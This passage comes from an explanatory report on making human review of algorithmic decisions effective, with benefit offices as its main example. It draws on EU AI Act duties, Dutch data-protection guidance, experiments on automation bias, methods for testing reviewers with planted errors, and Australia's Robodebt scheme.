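Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to diagnose such a case. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would help.
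- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out, so she must be alert and able to keep her attention on the work.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and weighs the interests of the people involved in a suitable way.

The Polish advisers fell short on all four. An override that a manager has prohibited comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", an action that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. The advisers knew less than they needed to because they lacked guidelines, and overwork must have limited their attention. Fear gave them a reason to protect themselves before the job seeker.

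EDPS restates the conditions as means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency and fitting intentions. Agency replaces self-control, which shifts attention from the reviewer's state of mind to her employer. A caseworker who is alert but afraid of her manager arguably still has self-control, but she has little agency. The change helps anyone designing the job, because an employer can do more about a reviewer's fear than about her inattention.

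According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. So an agency can't fairly blame a caseworker for missing an error if it gave her four minutes and no access to the pay slips. But they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. An inspector can use the four conditions to identify what is missing, but will still have to argue about where the threshold lies.

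Intentions are the hardest of the four to arrange. EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending recommendations from fair and unfair AI systems. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A personnel manager's job of inviting the best candidates can conflict with checking the selection for unfairness, so it helps to have somebody else do the checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but that design may not stop a reviewer who means harm.

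### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act divides responsibility for these conditions between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses them.

| Condition | Article 14: the provider's design must let the reviewer | Article 26: the deployer must | What the articles leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Choose someone with the necessary authority | Whether colleagues who use that authority get into trouble |
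| Access to information | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output | Choose someone with the necessary competence and training | Whether she sees facts that the system did not use |
| Agency | Remain aware of automation bias | Give her the necessary support | How many minutes she has for a file |
| Fitting intentions | No specific duty | No specific duty | Whose interests she puts first |

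Neither article applies yet. Under the amendment that came into force in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits, recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates.

A benefit agency has to organise its reviews before then, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, including to systems that the AI Act may not cover. The Act's definition of AI probably excludes a system as simple as Poland's tool, which added up points under rules that people had written. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws contain too little on the quality of human involvement. She wants organisations' impact assessments to cover the reviewers, with requirements for their competence and a review of their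 performance.

### What the reviewer may take into account

The Dutch authority's guidance is more practical. The authority published a consultation text in March 2025 and the final version in July, both covering four topics: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* summarises the final version as a list of requirements, but the authority itself presents it as practical help in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In the March text, the authority warns that not every question will suit every process.

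An organisation has to decide whether reviewers may look beyond the data that the algorithm used. If they may not, reviews are quick, the organisation collects less personal information, and reviewers' individual prejudices have less influence. But reviewers will then miss simple explanations. In the March text, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives three examples: a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected, and a warehouse worker who clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment.

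The authority favours letting reviewers look further, since a decision may count as solely automated if they cannot. It also recognises that asking for more information can itself be a burden, and that the law restricts the use of sensitive data. A benefit office could list the extra facts that often matter, let caseworkers add others, and say when caseworkers should contact the applicant. The fruit picker's caseworker could then ask for her pay slips, and phone her if they did not explain the pattern, but would have no reason to ask about her health.

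The office could also give the caseworker and the algorithm different parts of the assessment. Software can check whether a job applicant has the minimum years of experience, while a person contributes a separate judgment about the quality of the letter. When both judge the same quality, the algorithm's score tends to carry more weight. The authority imagines software that gives an applicant a 9 for leadership based on his writing style. An interviewer who thinks he lacks leadership may start to doubt herself, because she can't explain her impression with the precision of a score.

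An employer that accepts the reviewer's impression without reasons also lets in prejudice, but if it demands proof, she will almost never be able to override the score. A reasonable compromise is to ask her for an observation that a colleague could assess, for example that the applicant could not describe a time when he had led other people.

A reviewer also needs to understand in outline how the algorithm reaches its results. Otherwise, she would have to redo the whole assessment to evaluate a result. In specialised work such as medicine, one person may not master both the subject and the software. For such cases, the authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which those who decide about people work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. A team brings more knowledge but costs more, and each member may assume that another has checked the doubtful part.

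### What the screen shows, and in what order

If the fruit picker's caseworker sees the risk score of 71 before she opens the file, she will probably read the irregular pay slips as something to investigate. If she opens the file first, the same pay slips look like a seasonal worker's. People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, which psychologists call anchoring.

Showing the output first saves time and points the reviewer to the part of the file that may need attention, while showing it afterwards gives the office an independent opinion to compare with the output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to counter anchoring in part, although it makes them like the system less. Reviewers must also read every file in full. For a refusal of social assistance, where a mistake can leave someone without an income, the extra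 time is probably justified. The caseworker would note a provisional answer, see the output, and then decide.

Hiding the score does not help much if the caseworker knows that the algorithm flagged every file she reviews. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests adding files on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, and regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm.

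The amount of data shown to reviewers is also a compromise. With too little, they have no good grounds to disagree, but an algorithm may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in. Reviewers also need context, since a risk score of 0.5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. A short explanation of the main factors could help, but it can also make a wrong output more persuasive. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily understood explanation. Showing the main factors next to the documents they came from would be safer, because the caseworker could compare "irregular income" with the actual pay slips.

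Small details of the screen design can bias reviewers. A red score suggests guilt, and a list sorted alphabetically by place name may lead to more investigations of people in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer. If the only buttons are "yes" and "no", the caseworker can't arrange the tailored solution she might have found before the software was introduced. The authority also suggests varying how results appear, to stop reviewers from reviewing cases without thinking. It adds that a different presentation may change the decision, which would be unfair to applicants with similar files. Control questions in the middle of a review are less likely to have this effect.

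### When to step in, and with how much time

Having a reviewer check a complete result at the end of the process is the easiest arrangement to add to existing software, but by then the algorithm has practically made the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that a thorough analysis at this stage can still be meaningful. The reviewer has more influence if the algorithm supplies only part of the information and she draws the conclusion. For example, a teacher can interpret separate facts about a pupil's attendance and homework more freely than the label "slacker", which she would have to argue against. Interpreting the facts takes more work and probably leads to more variation between teachers.

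People can also check the input, the intermediate results and the outcome, so an agency can correct a wrong income figure before it affects the score. This is the most expensive option, and makes most sense where errors in the source data are common.

The authority does not prescribe a number of minutes per case, because this depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets for the number of files, which put reviewers under time pressure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and recovery periods after demanding decisions.

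A time limit set at the average leaves too little time for hard files. If four files in five take 12 minutes and the fifth takes 52, the average is 20 minutes. A caseworker who must finish every file within 20 minutes will have time to spare on the easy ones but will cut short the hard ones, where she is most needed. An agency can avoid this by timing experienced caseworkers on a realistic mix of files, using the total time to set a maximum number of files per day, and letting caseworkers divide the day as they see fit.

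Reviewers also need a practical way to use their authority. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives a message that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked the message to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to correct it. EDPS recommends stating the power to override in the task description and making the override button easy to reach. Staff should also be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. For decisions with serious consequences, EDPS proposes that at least two people review the case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. This roughly doubles the cost, and the second review adds little if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision.

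The Dutch authority is less clear about mistakes. It writes that organisations should not punish reviewers for making them, but also that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for the reviewer. An agency therefore has to decide for itself which mistakes to punish. It could respond to honest misjudgements with feedback and reserve sanctions for reviewers who did not open the file. Most importantly, wrongly accepting an output should have the same consequences as wrongly rejecting one, because otherwise the safest course for reviewers is always to agree with the computer.

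### Who answers for the result

The guidance on governance is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. It recommends at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs, another watches for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third enforces laws and contracts.

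If a caseworker in a benefit office notices that the algorithm flags people with little education unusually often, she should be able to tell someone who can get the algorithm changed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants organisations to use such observations without making the caseworker responsible for supervising the whole process. It advises them to record in the data protection impact assessment what the human does and at which stage, and to involve reviewers in designing the process and software. Caseworkers know which facts a form leaves out, and a trial with them shows how long a review takes before the agency sets staffing levels. Training and regular tests of reviewers' work are also part of governance. The authority notes that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, as the Polish handbook did.

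More review can't make up for a bad system. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens soon applied its guidance to the Dutch tax service, which had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases. Its *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) records that the service reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools, reported none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. The authority did not accept the reports of human intervention as evidence that it was meaningful, and told the service to investigate.

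It set three requirements. The employee must have all relevant data, including anything the taxpayer can add, and be able to weigh individual circumstances. She must be competent to decide and understand broadly how the tool makes its selections. She must also be able to go against the algorithm, and do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders her, the decision may still count as solely automated. A supervisor therefore learns very little from an inventory that records only whether a human was involved.

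### Signs that review has become a signature

Override rates and planted-error tests can measure whether reviewers make a difference, but some bad arrangements, such as targets that reward speed, are visible without measurement. EDPS reports that where Robodebt did require employees to validate debt notices, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Those employees had the power to stop wrong notices, but the targets gave them a reason not to use it.

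Another bad sign is a form that reviewers must complete only when they disagree. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to report each override may let an output stand if they have no good explanation for rejecting it. The form also takes time. A caseworker with 125 hours a month and 20 minutes per file can finish 375 files if she accepts every output. If an override takes 15 minutes longer and she makes 40 of them, she finishes 345. On a chart of completed files, she looks slower than a colleague who never disagrees. The agency could ask for one sentence of reasons in both cases, or have a senior caseworker question a random sample of acceptances as closely as overrides. Either would take some time, but agreeing would no longer be the easier choice.

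Another warning sign is that reviewers see only the data the algorithm used. A caseworker who has the same income figures but no pay slips can check the arithmetic, but she can't discover that a fruit picker's work is seasonal. An inspector can check for this problem in ten minutes by sitting next to her and asking what records would change her mind and whether she can open them.

### What organisations found hard

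Government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the consultation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises their answers without naming the respondents. Several asked what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 and when it affects someone significantly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens promised further work on the key terms, but its final guidance leaves both questions open. Organisations therefore got advice on how to design human intervention before they had clear guidance on when they need it.

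Some respondents thought that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in an understandable way, as with machine learning that looks for complex patterns. The authority was more hopeful in its March text, where it pointed to techniques under development that may give enough insight. An office that has to decide now is safer following the respondents' view. If caseworkers can't follow a model well enough to disagree with it, the office should use a simpler one or keep the original model's output out of the decision. Some respondents also went further than the authority on timing and argued that an algorithm should never give the reviewer a finished decision.

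Another difficulty was that both the reviewer and the algorithm can be biased. Respondents described reviewers who follow the algorithm for one group of people and trust their own judgement for another. For example, a caseworker might accept high scores for seasonal workers but question them for office staff. Her overall override rate could seem acceptable even if the seasonal workers got no real review, so her office would have to compare her decisions across groups to notice. Organisations that buy their software also asked whether they can make demands of an external developer or must accept design choices that restrict what their reviewers can do.

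Several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. They pointed out that errors often result from broader choices, and that a reviewer's presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Their suggestions included putting a named senior person in charge of the process, training managers as well as reviewers, and setting a fixed procedure for doubtful cases. One inexpensive proposal was to let reviewers record in the software that they disagree with the algorithm. If Polish advisers had been able to do that without fear, the ministry would have had a list of the profiles its own staff thought were wrong.

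## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A caseworker may let wrong refusals through even when she has enough time, the right records and a manager who backs her. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks this usually happens. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and Green concluded that it mostly doesn't, based on research on how people use algorithms.

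In some of Green's examples, people trust a computer too much, and in others they overrule it badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green thinks this is partly because of the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder for them than making the predictions.

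If he is right, a rule that requires a human reviewer can do harm. It reassures the public about a system the agency should never have bought, and it gives the agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green therefore wants agencies to provide evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that decisions improve. He suggests testing laypeople first, because they are quick to recruit, then testing the staff who will do the work, and monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the system. Such trials are feasible.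 In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had physicians see simulated patients with the help of an AI assistant, and set out to measure over-reliance as well as accuracy.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats human oversight as a means to fairness, which it says includes accountability and empathy. The fruit picker may reasonably want a person to listen to her and answer for a refusal, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the computer. But an office that keeps reviewers for this reason shouldn't present them as a protection against errors.

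One can also question the evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Green himself mentions a real-world exception in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Newer experiments also have more mixed results than his article suggests. Still, his demand for evidence makes sense even if he is too pessimistic, because if oversight works in some offices and fails in others, each office has more reason to test its own.

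### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a Joint Research Centre experiment that measured how professionals in hiring and lending responded to good and bad advice. The researchers first had about 500 members of the public in Germany and Italy play the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither.

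The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals to make 12 choices each, every time between two applicants. Professionals earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, or if the person they lent to repaid more. About a third got no advice, a third got advice from the generic system and a third got advice from the fair one, and the researchers told them which they had.

| Average result | No advice | Generic system | Fair system |
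|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, if the professional had always followed the advice | | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| The same, if the professional had always followed the advice | | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Advice made almost no difference to how well the professionals chose, because they largely ignored it. They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. In their conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

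Yet the generic system's bias affected who got the job or the loan. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women. With the generic system, this tendency disappeared, male professionals began to favour men, and Italian applicants did worse. The fair system removed the gender bias, but German professionals still preferred Germans. The professionals missed most of the benefit of the advice but adopted some of its bias.

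The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who used the generic system thought it was as fair as the others thought theirs was, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. How much the professionals said they relied on the advice was not significantly related to how often they followed it. An office therefore can't use a questionnaire to find out whether its reviewers follow the computer's advice.

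Catching errors was harder in this experiment than it is in many real jobs. The professionals saw only the facts that the system had used, so they couldn't discover a misplaced comma or ask for a pay slip. Experience in hiring probably doesn't help much in guessing how fast a stranger adds up numbers, and without advice the professionals did no better than chance. The researchers had too little data to test their systems on a separate set of applicants, so the gain from always following the advice may be smaller than the table shows.

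### Wrong advice, and reviewers who reject it

Earlier medical experiments found that participants trusted AI advice too much. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong advice than without help.

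Experience seems to make people less prone to automation bias, though how much less is uncertain. In a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of this bias were about 90% lower among doctors at the higher of two training levels. The study had only 20 participants, who judged written cases without looking at images.

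Many policies rely on explanations to help reviewers spot mistakes, but the older evidence is discouraging. In the 2021 antidepressant experiment, a simple explanation made wrong advice more harmful. Green also cites research in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors.

Later work suggests that the form of the explanation matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. A second received a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation. A third received the model's diagnosis as the first in a list of five possibilities with short justifications. A fourth received it with the model's step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was right 12.2 percentage points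 more often than the group that worked alone. The other two groups did slightly better than the group that worked alone, but those differences could be due to chance.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning adopted the diagnosis in about 30% of cases. Those who saw a list of alternative diagnoses adopted the wrong first one in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The list seems to have made the top suggestion more persuasive, although one might expect alternatives to encourage radiologists to think for themselves.

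Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures only partly support this, because radiologists who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. A benefit office could reasonably try showing caseworkers the steps behind a score, but it should test the new screen before relying on it.

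*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to office work, asking 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. This supports the earlier warning about forms that reviewers complete only when they disagree. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who liked automation relied on it too much.

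Recruiting sceptics has a drawback, since the hiring and lending professionals show that distrust can also lead people to disregard good advice. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* were also online workers with no responsibility for an applicant, and reviewers' attitudes may matter less in a job with training and colleagues.

Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a 2026 trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist's appointment. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were evidently not just copying its assessments. But the researchers did not plant mistakes, and the trial therefore can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

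In the two radiology experiments, doctors resisted wrong advice between about a fifth and three quarters of the time. That range is too wide for a benefit office to assume that its own caseworkers are near the top of it.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often reviewers reject an output, as a starting point for further investigation. The software has to store the original output, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. The office also has to define an override. Turning a refusal into a grant counts, but correcting a postcode counts only if it changes the result. The office needs to count changes from refusal to grant separately from changes from grant to refusal, because a rise in one can hide a fall in the other in a combined total. Green would also have agencies track overrides for racial disparities.

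Suppose two benefit offices use the same algorithm. Each office reviews 10,000 cases, and the algorithm gets 500 of them wrong. The reviewers in each office change 200 outputs, an override rate of 2%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs put right | 100 | 190 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 400 | 310 |
| Errors left after review | 500 | 320 |

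At 20 minutes per file, Office A has spent 3,333 hours on review and has as many errors as it would have had without review, although some of them now affect different people. Office B has removed 180 errors, more than a third of its total. Changing 2% of decisions could leave 300 errors, if every change were right, or 700, if every change were wrong.

A target would make the figure even less useful. If a manager required reviewers to change at least 5% of outputs, the reviewers could comply by changing outputs more or less at random.

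To tell the offices apart, experienced colleagues could decide 50 of the changed files again, without seeing the algorithm's output or the reviewer's decision. They would agree with about 25 of the changes in Office A and 47 or 48 in Office B. This check would take about 17 hours and show how often reviewers replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

Errors the reviewers missed are much harder to find this way, because they are scattered among 9,800 accepted files. If the colleagues spent another 67 hours checking 200 of those files, they would find about eight errors in Office A and six in Office B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

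### Planting errors

The authority's other suggestion is "mystery shopping", a term from retail, where companies send pretend customers into their shops. An office deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. Since the office knows where these errors are, it doesn't have to search thousands of files for them. It could proceed as follows:

1. List the kinds of mistake that the system has made or might make, some easy to spot and some hard. Examples are a misplaced comma, income that belongs to someone with the same name, and a seasonal worker with a high risk score. Include wrong grants as well as wrong refusals.
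2. Build fictitious files around these mistakes. Two experienced caseworkers independently decide each file, and the office drops any file on which they disagree.
3. Define what counts as a catch. A reviewer might change the output, or refer the file to a colleague because of the planted mistake.
4. Mix the files into ordinary work over several weeks.
5. Show the reviewers afterwards which files were planted, and discuss the misses with them.

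Planted errors should be rare. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and people who see that many mistakes may become more alert than usual or more confused. If the benefit office adds 100 planted errors to 10,000 files, 500 of which are already wrong, the share of wrong outputs rises only from 5% to just under 6%.

The test must not put real applicants at risk. If the office attached a false score to the fruit picker's own file and her caseworker missed it, the fruit picker could lose her income. Fictitious files avoid this. A coordinator keeps a list of them and stops each one after the reviewer's decision, before the software sends a letter, pays money or passes data to another agency. She also removes them from the office's statistics and from any data that the provider uses to retrain the algorithm. A conscientious reviewer may try to phone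 the applicant, so someone has to be ready to answer as the applicant. Reviewing 100 extra files takes about 33 hours, and the office should add staff time for this so that real applicants don't wait longer.

Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not when. They should also know that the office uses the results to improve the process. Otherwise they may reject outputs just to be safe, which would raise the detection rate but also overturn correct decisions. Feedback is also valuable in itself. The professionals in the hiring and lending study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving people data on their own performance and biases.

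Suppose Office A plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 20. The detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The interval is needed because a team that catches 15% or 25% of such errors in the long run could easily catch 20 out of 100 in one test. If the office planted 25 errors and reviewers caught five, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would be about 9% to 39%.

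Even 100 errors are too few to rank individual reviewers. Eight caseworkers would get about 12 each. If all eight were equally good, it would be normal for one caseworker to catch at most one error and for another to catch four or more. A manager who reprimanded the first and praised the second would mostly be responding to chance.

A planted-error test can measure only mistakes that somebody thought of. If nobody in the office knows that the algorithm misreads the income of people with two employers, nobody will plant that error. The test also depends on the office's idea of a correct decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a different experiment on AI in public services, makes the same reservation about human-assigned labels, which may sometimes be wrong.

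The test can also miss discrimination, because each decision may look defensible by itself. The German professionals' preference for Germans showed up only across thousands of choices. An office could plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality and compare the decisions, but it would need many pairs to detect a moderate bias.

Neither test covers cases that never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system passes on to people. If the benefit agency's software grants 7,000 applications a month automatically, the caseworkers' detection rate excludes any errors in those. The agency can plant some errors before the software sorts the applications and count how many reach a caseworker.

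### Acting on a poor result

Before it runs the test, the office should decide what result it would accept, because afterwards the people who bought the system may find reasons to accept almost any result. The threshold depends on how a missed error affects the applicant. For refusals of social assistance, catching one error in five is not enough.

The 80 misses can help the office find out why reviewers missed the errors. EDPS (2026) lists the error detection rate and the override frequency as possible measures of oversight, and recommends analysing the root causes of failures. Reviewers who never opened the pay slips may need more time, while those who noticed the mistake and let it stand may be afraid to override. The office can then redesign the part of the review that caused the misses and repeat the test with new errors, since staff will remember the old ones.

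Repairing the algorithm may achieve more than improving review. Office A's reviewers catch only 20% of the 500 wrong outputs and miss 400. They would miss 200 if the office tripled their detection rate to 60%, or if the provider halved the algorithm's errors to 250 and they still caught 20%. Tired reviewers would struggle to triple their detection rate, whereas a single correction to how the algorithm treats seasonal income might remove many errors. The gain could be somewhat smaller, because people may look less carefully when mistakes become rare.

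Whether an office should stop using the algorithm depends on how well it would do without it. The office can estimate this if reviewers regularly decide some cases without the algorithm, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests. Suppose caseworkers make 400 errors in 10,000 comparable files without the algorithm. Office B is better off using it, since it makes only 320 errors with it. Office A makes 500, and if neither a new review process nor a repair makes it better off with the algorithm than without, it should stop using the algorithm for these decisions. Green likewise recommends improving algorithms that need frequent overrides and abandoning them if that fails. He also accepts that a reliable algorithm may do better with less human involvement when decisions need little discretion, so an office should not respond to every poor result by adding reviewers.

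Until Office A has solved the problem, it should not count its reviewers as a safeguard. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. Office A would then need to check whether it has a legal basis for automated decisions. EDPS also recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete. Even caseworkers who did well in an earlier test may miss the new version's mistakes, so the office needs to plant a fresh set of errors after each major update.

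## Building systems that can be checked, stopped and replaced

Reviewers can correct a wrong output only if they can see evidence that it is wrong. If the mistake is in the rule behind every output, checking the arithmetic will not reveal it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, had this kind of mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's central method did not give accurate results or comply with social security law.

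### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia adjusts benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings themselves. The Department of Human Services had long compared these reports with the annual totals that employers gave the tax office, but only to choose files for checking. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for more detailed pay records.

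Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. The department told people to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not answer, could not disprove the figure, or confirmed the annual total, the software averaged that total over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee chapter, describes this as largely outsourcing the checks to the recipients.

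Suppose the fruit picker lived in Australia. The figures here are invented and simplified. She has no income for 13 fortnights and receives benefit, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 and receives no benefit. She reports this correctly, and her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
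|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment the system calculates | A$425 | None, as she received no benefit |

The system takes half of the A$850 above the threshold, which is A$425, and multiplies it by 13, producing a debt of A$5,525 for a woman who owes nothing. The 10% penalty that the scheme added to debts would raise this to A$6,077.50.

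Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so a test on salaried office workers would not have revealed the problem. But most benefit recipients had irregular incomes. The department knew this mattered, because in 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023). Professor Whiteford, who analysed the data for the Commission, told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

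### Why staff and tribunals could not rescue it

Staff were involved in Robodebt for much of the time it ran. From July 2015 they ran a manual version, which greatly increased the use of averaging before the online system existed. The online version removed most of the staff from the process, and in September 2016 it expanded from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme.

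After a public outcry, the minister required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts in the following years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the first online version and 928,751 under the two later ones, so about four in five reviews took place after the government had put a person back in the process.

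Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, could have corrected individual files but had no way to change the rule. She told her supervisor, a help desk and her directors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Commission.

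Targets made it harder still to slow down. A contract worker quoted in YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* said staff had to finalise three reviews a day and 15 a week. The department denied setting such a quota. The evidence about senior staff is firmer because it comes from testimony to the Commission. A general manager testified that they resisted an overhaul because the budget required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022).

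Tribunal members also set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department recalculated those people's debts and otherwise ignored the rulings. The Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this scale. The government did not stop basing debts solely on averaging until November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Two young men caught up in the scheme had died by suicide, and the Commission heard from their mothers.

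### Testing before use

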